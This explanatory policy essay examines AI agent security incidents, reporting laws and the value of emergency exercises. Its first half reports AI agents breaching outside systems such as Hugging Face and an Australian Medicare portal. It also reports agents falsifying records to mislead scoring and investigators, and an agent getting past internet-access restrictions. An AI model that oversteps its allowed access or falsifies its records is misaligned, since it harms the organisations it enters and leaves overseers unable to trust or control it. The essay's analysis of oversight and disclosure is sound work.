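OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents had also found a way to falsify parts of the records of what they had done, which matters for containment because investigators rely on these records. About 7 per cent of the records the team evaluated contained such falsifications, all small.

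The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for their analysis. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly out of worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

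Wijk and colleagues did not investigate OpenAI's response, which is the larger limitation for judging readiness. They did not check how OpenAI handled the June alert, whether it could have acted sooner or whether its planned changes were adequate. The evidence on those points comes mainly from OpenAI. It is fairly credible because much of it is embarrassing to the company, and Hugging Face's account confirms part of the timeline. But an outsider might have asked who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew.

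### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. The agent read some files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

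Nobody noticed the incident for 54 days. OpenAI had begun searching its old records after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September. It explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

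The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the response using documents tabled in parliament. Services Australia staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

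OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian government added to it. A company that wants to report a dangerous event at night needs a phone number that someone will answer, and that person needs to know which other agencies to call. The government also has to explain why it missed the intrusion, which its investigation will cover, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

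At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company should have told those affected much sooner and had learned to "inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

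### Other companies and an abandoned wiki

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Software that one model published ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to a brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

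The table counts days from the first entry into the victim's systems and uses Australian dates for Medicare.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's first three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer noticed | 8 days | 54 days | — |
| Breach closed | 2 days, by the victim | 88 days, when the portal went offline | — |
| Developer told the victim | 9 days | 83 days | — |
| Public learned of the developer's role | 10 days | 97 days | Three to four months after the earliest |
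| What changed | OpenAI tightened its test systems and monitoring | Australia set up a taskforce, and OpenAI promised to report sooner | Anthropic paused some tests and training |

In another case, outside researchers published evidence in early September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The posts did little harm, but similar behaviour had preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so earlier disclosure might have helped other developers recognise the danger.

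OpenAI published a voluntary reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It came with six reports, which Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describes as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. According to an Australian official's email, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If that promise had existed in August and the clock had started when OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, the 12-business-day limit would have expired on 28 August. OpenAI decides when a case is ready, so a difficult one could still take longer.

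Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic told an Australian hearing that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites. That could mean its agents behaved better there, or that it had searched less thoroughly. A rule that punished companies for having many incidents would favour companies that did not search for them.

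### Pauses in training

The companies also stopped work they wanted to do. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. The August pauses went further by affecting models OpenAI planned to sell. Its largest planned training run for such a model stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

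OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on the 20th. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had disclosed the incident and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It disclosed the incident within five days, which is far better than 97 days. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, its chief executive said in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

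No law required these pauses, and every week of delay gave competitors time to catch up. They are good evidence that companies will accept a real disadvantage soon after a frightening event. They are weaker evidence about containment, because each began after agents had already escaped. A company also has selfish reasons to stop using a model that attacks the company's own network, as OpenAI's did, and would have less reason to stop using one that endangered only strangers.

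### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model. The second is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

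New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's definition of an incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the code and that the reports go to authorities, not the public.

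The last two rows of the table apply each rule to the Medicare breach, counting time from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the case.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
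| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety body in the 24-hour case | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Deadline in the Medicare case | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August, as a cybersecurity breach |
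| Would the duty have applied? | No | No | Probably not |

OpenAI's email arrived two weeks after the latest of these dates, but the company probably broke none of the rules. California's law did not apply because nobody died or was injured and, as far as anyone has said, the agent did not deceive OpenAI when it got around Services Australia's controls. New York's law was not yet in force and probably would not have covered the breach anyway. For OpenAI to have broken Europe's rules, a regulator would have had to treat a low-impact intrusion as serious and decide that the rules covered an internal research agent whose victim was in Australia.

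Even if all three duties had applied, none would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The reports would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York and Brussels, who might not have passed them on. American rules for hospitals and other essential services will have a similar gap, because they require the victim to report an attack, and the victim may not have noticed it.

The Hugging Face breach comes closer to California's definition. The agents falsified records to mislead the test's scoring system, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public might not know if OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

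Illinois's SB 315 addresses audits, which could catch a different kind of failure. An auditor who compared a company's written response plan with its decisions could ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June. But an audit usually comes months after the incident, so it cannot replace a prompt warning to the victim.

The Australian government is considering going further by making it compulsory to report cyber incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government has sought advice on whether the breach was a crime. The most useful new rule would write into law the lesson that Kwon says OpenAI has already learned. It would require a developer to tell the victim within, say, 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a breach, and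 to fill in the details later.

### How much credit the companies deserve

People who favour voluntary action can point to how much OpenAI disclosed, which is more than most hospitals or banks reveal after a breach. In its report, OpenAI timed many of the agents' actions to the minute and admitted that staff let the test continue after the June alert. It also gave outside researchers more than a thousand complete records, which METR and Redwood called an excellent precedent.

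OpenAI's disclosure to Hugging Face is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because OpenAI would probably have had to explain itself soon anyway. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI computer in their evidence. The Medicare breach is a better test of voluntary honesty, because OpenAI could have kept quiet and might never have been caught. OpenAI did report that breach, but took 29 days after documenting it.

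A delay like that could be disastrous in a biological emergency. Suppose a company found that a user had sought help with a pathogen and spent 29 days checking the facts before telling a health agency. If an outbreak had already begun and infections doubled every week, the number of cases would have grown about 18-fold by the time the agency heard. An early warning might be a false alarm, but the agency can investigate it quietly.

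The record on containment is worse. OpenAI had the relevant information and the power to stop the tests, yet it let them continue in June and restarted them in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A reporting law would not have directly corrected those decisions, but it might have given staff a reason to tell senior managers in May if they had known that an unexplained escape would trigger a legal reporting deadline.

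OpenAI's new procedures address this weakness. Monitoring software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. If staff cannot tell within another 30 minutes whether the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work, whereas on 27 June uncertainty was not a reason to stop. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the system after studying this attack, and the next one may look different. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

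The cases suggest that companies investigate thoroughly once they accept that something serious has happened, but are slow to recognise it and to tell outsiders. Voluntary action has worked best for fixing problems and worst for early warning, which is what hospitals and governments most need.

### Response plans that nobody has to rehearse

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI had an incident response plan before the summer, but the warning signs did not reach the right people. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's incident-reporting rules do not require a developer to rehearse its plan with a health department or a cyber agency, and the voluntary White House accord does not mention such drills.

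Existing law could make drills partly binding, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company committed in that framework to a yearly exercise with CISA and a state health department, it would have to hold one. But the company could later remove the commitment, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

In September, the Medicare email took more than five days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. A joint exercise could begin by recreating that situation. A company would send a realistic warning at 2.42 in the morning, and evaluators would time how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act. The exercise would cost very little and would test the government as well as the company.

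### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be a public register that records, for every incident, when it began, when the developer noticed it, when the breach was closed and when the victim learned of it. OpenAI could start with the roughly 100 organisations it has already notified. The case for voluntary action would be much stronger if the typical gap between discovery and notification fell from weeks to two or three days and stayed there through 2027. But if it fell only where New York's 72-hour rule applied, the improvement would be due to the law.

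A register would still leave out incidents that nobody had found. Outside researchers could help estimate how many there are. Suppose they found 20 incidents by their own methods, and the company had already logged 15 of them. If those 20 were a fair sample, the company would be catching about three-quarters of all incidents. If it had logged only five, it would be catching about a quarter, and its assurances would be much less credible.

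Someone independent also has to find out why the failures happened. METR has called for outside investigations of root causes, and The Decoder lists the access it thinks investigators need, including complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. The interviews matter most for assessing readiness, because records of what the agents did cannot explain why a person on duty decided to let them continue. If access is voluntary, a company can refuse it after its worst incident, so legislators may have to guarantee it for any breach above a set level of harm.

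## Do exercises show whether a system is ready?

An exercise should reveal the weaknesses that would make a response fail, in time to correct them before a real incident. Governments have long rehearsed their responses to pandemics, and several organisations have recently added scenarios in which AI helps the attacker. The older exercises provide more evidence about whether rehearsal works, because real emergencies followed some of them.

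### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

In June 2001, a group of mostly former senior officials spent two days at an air force base near Washington playing the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. By the 13th day of the scenario, the disease had infected 16,000 people in 25 states, and the country had almost used up its 12 million doses of vaccine. The organisers, who included a Johns Hopkins biodefence centre, concluded that the vaccine shortage had left the leaders with few choices and that hospitals could not absorb a surge of patients.

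By 2003 the government had enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 probably did more than Dark Winter to persuade Congress to pay for it. The government had less success vaccinating the health workers who would treat the first patients. Officials hoped to vaccinate about 500,000, but only about 40,000 took part. Many of those who declined worried about rare but serious side effects or doubted that an attack would come.

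No smallpox attack followed the 2001 exercise, and the closest thing to a real test was the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease. The United States had plenty of the older smallpox vaccine, but doctors largely avoided it because of its side effects, and a safer vaccine was scarce at first. Players in the exercise had discussed how many doses the country needed but had less reason to ask which vaccine doctors would be willing to give.

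The designers had also assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Later in 2001, British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated that each would infect roughly four to six. At that rate the 12 million doses would have lasted longer, so the designers' assumption caused part of the shortage.

### Cygnus

Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a command post exercise, in which officials make decisions and exchange messages but nobody moves patients or equipment. The scenario started in the seventh week of a pandemic close to the government's worst case, in which half the population might fall ill.

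Public Health England concluded that the country's command structures were sound, but its plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Local officials lacked joint plans for extra patients, excess deaths and social care. They also doubted that care services could look after all the patients hospitals planned to discharge early to free beds.

That warning proved accurate. According to the National Audit Office, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in the month from mid-March 2020, before the government required routine coronavirus testing of such patients.

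Officials judged that eight of the report's 22 lessons had been fully addressed, six had been partly addressed and eight were still in progress, according to an undated analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). They counted new plans and policies as progress, so even a lesson they considered fully addressed might not have changed what a care home could do.

Some of the work did help. One lesson was to consider changing the law to make a severe pandemic easier to manage, and in 2020 ministers based the Coronavirus Act on a bill that officials had already drafted for influenza. The draft saved time but lacked some of the powers they needed. Another recommendation was for a single document explaining how the whole response would work, since the existing guidance was spread across the national strategy and at least eight other publications. The Cabinet Office developed such a document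 in 2025, eight years after the report.

The government kept the Cygnus report confidential until October 2020, months after The Guardian published a leaked copy. Care home managers could not press ministers to correct a weakness because they hadn't heard about it.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. British plans concentrated on influenza and on coping with a disease that had already spread widely, and much less on stopping the spread.

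Cygnus had the same gap. The exercise started in week seven, so it left out the early period when officials try to find and contain cases. In 2020 that was one of the weakest parts of the response. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that scientists had an effective test by mid-January, but the UK had no system of widespread testing, tracing and isolation for several months. The findings come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, wrote that early efforts to contain the virus "were doomed to fail" because the system could handle so few cases.

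Rehearsing a different scenario would not have been enough by itself. In February 2016, British health officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, about MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and contact tracing and asked for further work on both. Britain still could not trace contacts on a large scale four years later.

### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise came closest to the real event. Between January and August 2019, the US health department led federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals through a simulated outbreak of a new influenza virus that travellers had brought from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

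According to a draft report from October 2019 that The New York Times later obtained, federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. All three problems returned in the spring of 2020. The health department led the response until mid-March, when the White House handed much of the coordination to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

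In the few months between the exercise and the pandemic, officials could have decided which agency would lead, though they had too little time to build a mask factory. Some of the findings were also known before the exercise, since the Strategic National Stockpile had made no large purchase to replace the masks it gave out in 2009.

In both countries, then, the exercises identified serious weaknesses correctly, and governments did not repair enough of them before the pandemic.

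### What Britain has learned from Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus involved all four UK nations and thousands of participants. It ran on three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025 and covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit its harm. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

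The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) explains that the planners deliberately chose a disease unlike those of recent pandemics. It reports early findings that decision-making roles needed to be clearer, especially for local services, and that departments needed to agree which workers would get protective equipment first. Officials also needed to know more about which restrictions work against diseases that spread in different ways. Earlier work on the legal powers ministers might need did prove useful.

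Cygnus had also revealed unclear roles nine years earlier. But the Cabinet Office had only just written its new central document, so Pegasus may have exposed faults in a new plan rather than an old failure to act. The full results should help show which it was.

Those results are late by the standard of the Inquiry, which recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. A fourth phase, on recovery, was due in summer 2026, and ministers promised the full report for the winter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). By early December, more than a year after the third phase, only the early findings were public.

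### Exercises with AI in the scenario

In February 2025, the security group NTI invited 14 senior people from government, industry and research to a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference. They included the chair of the vaccine coalition CEPI, the chief executive of a DNA company and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. In the scenario, an extremist group with trained virologists uses AI design tools to alter an enterovirus (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). Cases rise from 55,000 to 363,000 in four weeks, and the scenario then skips ahead a year, to more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

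In the last part, the participants acted as an international commission and judged ways to stop the next such attack. Nobody wanted to wait and see. They were most hopeful about managed access, which means checking who people are before letting them use the most powerful biological design tools. They disagreed about software that screens the tools' output, and one said current versions "aren't very good".

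Severance and colleagues also list the scenario's plausibility as a finding. This is useful as the opinion of 14 well-informed people, but the exercise adds little support for it because the attack's success was written into the script. So was the vaccine. Because nobody had to run a trial, find syringes or persuade frightened townspeople to get vaccinated, the participants learned more about policy than about readiness.

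RAND has run similar games many times with different players. One of its reports draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. In each game, RAND gave players one of five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and two crises involving energy supplies, and asked for immediate and longer-term responses. RAND presents the results as the players' views on what governments would need.

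RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers seven more games, each lasting two hours. Participants played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, and found poor communication between federal and state officials. A problem that appears with seven groups is less likely to reflect one group's personalities. But the players included law students and RAND researchers, so their slowness is weak evidence about how fast the real advisers would decide.

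In July 2026, the think tank CSIS hosted a war game for members of two House committees and their staff, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. In the scenario, China surrounds Taiwan with a military exercise in the summer of 2027, and suspected Chinese hackers attack American ports, railways and airports. Players had to choose which networks to defend first. An AI agent trained on public documents about both countries' cyber strategies played the attacker, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

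Unlike a written script, an AI opponent can react to what players do, but it is hard to know whether it reacts as China would, because China's real plans are secret. Reporters had to leave before the game began, and the public findings are mostly remarks by Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the participating legislators. He said Taiwan was ill-prepared for such a fight. He may be right, but a game among American legislators could not have measured Taiwan's defences.

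### NATO's Cyber Coalition

About 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part in Cyber Coalition 2026, which ended on 4 December. Most worked from their home countries through a secure test network in Estonia. They defended digital versions of their own systems, instead of an imaginary ally as in earlier years, while NATO hackers played the enemy. Attacks in the scenario cut power and stopped trains so that troops could not move, according to LB.ua's *НАТО провів свої наймасштабніші кібернавчання* (2026).

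This kind of exercise produces evidence that a tabletop can't, because participants have to operate a system while attackers try to stop them. The Irish Times (2026) describes a map that showed which countries' virtual power grids were still working. Ireland had two teams, with staff from the army, the health service and the national electricity company. One team lost control for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other never did.

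The attackers did not use AI, however. Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told The Irish Times that the exercise doesn't use it "at the moment," and the planners have security and ethical worries about introducing it. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said the same week that AI could reduce the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack to hours or minutes. A team that can defend a grid in the exercise may therefore be too slow to stop the AI-assisted attackers it will soon face.

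*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a smaller NATO exercise in November did include AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. That exercise trains people to attack, so it doesn't fill the gap for defenders.

Cyber Coalition's organisers also don't set out to rank the teams. In 2023 its director called it the only NATO cyber exercise that is not a competition, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023). Cooperation may be the right aim, because teams that fear a bad score might hide their mistakes, but without a ranking it is harder for outsiders to know which countries are ready. A three-day exercise in Poland in June 2026, which combined cyberattacks with AI-generated disinformation, had a clearer result. The teams protected the critical systems in two of three scenarios, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's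 *Guerre hybride* (2026).

### Confidence and performance

Most research on exercises relies on participants' opinions of them. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed this research in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* and found that participants usually reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards. Few studies tracked how participants performed in a later real emergency. Hsu and colleagues (2004) had earlier reviewed 21 studies on training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents. They found some signs that drills help, but not enough good evidence for firm conclusions.

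An exercise can raise people's confidence much more than their ability. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 100 nurses say before an exercise that they could work without computers, and 80 say so afterwards. If the number who can find a patient's allergies on paper within five minutes rises only from 40 to 45, the exercise has mostly made the nurses more confident. It may have done harm if managers now think the problem is solved.

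In 2016, New York City's health department tested how hospital staff behaved by sending actors to 49 emergency departments. The actors described symptoms and travel that suggested measles or MERS, and staff did not know that these patients were actors. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases Using Unannounced Mystery Patient Drills* (Foote et al., 2017) reports the results of 95 such visits. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78 per cent of visits, but washed their hands as they should in only 36 per cent. They masked and isolated 88 per cent of the patients they asked about recent travel, compared with 21 per cent of those they did not ask.

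A survey would probably have missed this, since few nurses would admit to not washing their hands. The results also suggested a cheap fix, making sure staff ask every feverish patient about travel. But the study doesn't show whether the drills improved later performance.

### What leaders can't learn from one another

A tabletop exercise can test a minister's decision to release a vaccine, but not whether the vaccine would reach patients. In a real outbreak, someone has to find the right pallets, a driver has to get them to the hospital, and a pharmacist has to be there to receive them. The hospital also needs cold storage, trained nurses and a list of who gets vaccinated first. If each of these six requirements has a 90 per cent chance of being met on time, and a failure at one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all six are met is about 53 per cent.

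Senior people also tend to describe how their organisation is supposed to work according to its plans. A hospital's chief executive may know that it has backups but not that the only technician who can restore them works days. The night nurse knows where the paper charts are, or that they have been missing since the ward moved. The two are unlikely to share this knowledge at a meeting in Munich or Washington.

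Tabletop exercises are still the best way to settle some questions for leaders, such as who may order an AI company to switch off a model. A few hours of argument can show that two agencies both think they are in charge. But an agreement reached this way isn't evidence that a hospital ward could keep caring for patients overnight during an incident.

### What makes an exercise a test

Staff who know the date of an exercise can call in extra colleagues and read the plan the evening before. A surprise exercise shows how they work on an ordinary day. Surprise exercises could endanger patients if they are large, so hospitals would have to keep them small, as New York did, or have spare staff standing by.

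If planners set a pass mark before an exercise, participants can fail it. The objectives of Exercise Cygnus were to "exercise" plans and "explore" issues, which an organisation could do just by taking part. The planners could instead have required each region to find care for 500 discharged patients within a week.

Outside evaluators should score exercises. The Cygnus findings drew on evaluation reports from the participating organisations, who were frank in this case but had an obvious reason not to be. Publishing the results, without details that would help an attacker, then lets patients, legislators and other hospitals see them.

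Finally, someone has to track whether the problems an exercise exposes are fixed, and test again. In May 2016, a large counter-terrorism exercise in Manchester exposed poor communication between the police and the other emergency services. The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found that similar failures hampered the response a year later. After its April 2026 tabletop exercise on AI-driven cyberattacks, the US Army plans to try out new tools within 30 to 90 days, according to *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026). The 14 executives who took part came from technology companies, some of which could sell the Army those tools, so an outsider should judge whether the tools work.

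The table applies these five features to the exercises, using what is public about each.

| | Surprise | Pass mark set beforehand | Outside scoring | Results published | Repairs tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cygnus, 2016 | No | No | No | Four years later | Partly |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | No | None known | None known | Only after a leak | None known |
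| Pegasus, 2025 | No | None known | None known | Early findings | Actions planned to 2030 |
| NTI, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| RAND games, 2025–26 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Congress, 2026 | No | None known | None known | Press accounts | None known |
| Cyber Coalition, 2026 | Attacks partly, date no | None known | Partly, through the live map | Press accounts | None known |
| New York drills, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hospitals received feedback |

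New York's drills, among the smallest and simplest exercises in the table, come closest to a real test of readiness. The live attack tests that EU law requires of large banks share several of their features. None of the AI exercises would count as a test of readiness. Their organisers mostly wanted to inform policy, so it would be unfair to call them failures, but a government could not cite them as proof that it is prepared.

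### How to find out whether exercises predict anything

A good test score should predict how well a system performs in a real emergency. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are common enough to test whether scores do this. Suppose outside evaluators scored every American hospital each year on how well it worked without computers, and 100 hospitals a year then suffered serious attacks. Researchers could compare each hospital's score with the number of days it took to restore its records. They would need about 85 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate link (a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Detecting a weak link of 0.2 would take about 194 cases, or two years of attacks. They would also have to compare hospitals with similar budgets, because having more money might improve both a hospital's score and its recovery time.

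Pandemics are too rare to test whether exercises predict readiness, but governments can check whether the same faults recur from one exercise to the next. The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to the Scottish Government (2026), which would put the next one in autumn 2028 at the latest. Its planners could repeat some of the Pegasus tasks without warning and time them. If local officials still can't tell who makes the decisions, or protective equipment still goes to the wrong workers, then nobody will have fixed the problems that Pegasus identified.

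The AI tabletop exercises are meant to influence leaders, so they need a different measure. After NTI's exercise, Severance and colleagues recommended that governments set up AI safety institutes and pay for research into safeguards. Two years after such an exercise, the organisers could report which recommendations governments had adopted and ask the officials responsible whether the exercise had affected their decisions. If it rarely had, the money would be better spent on sending more actors to emergency departments.
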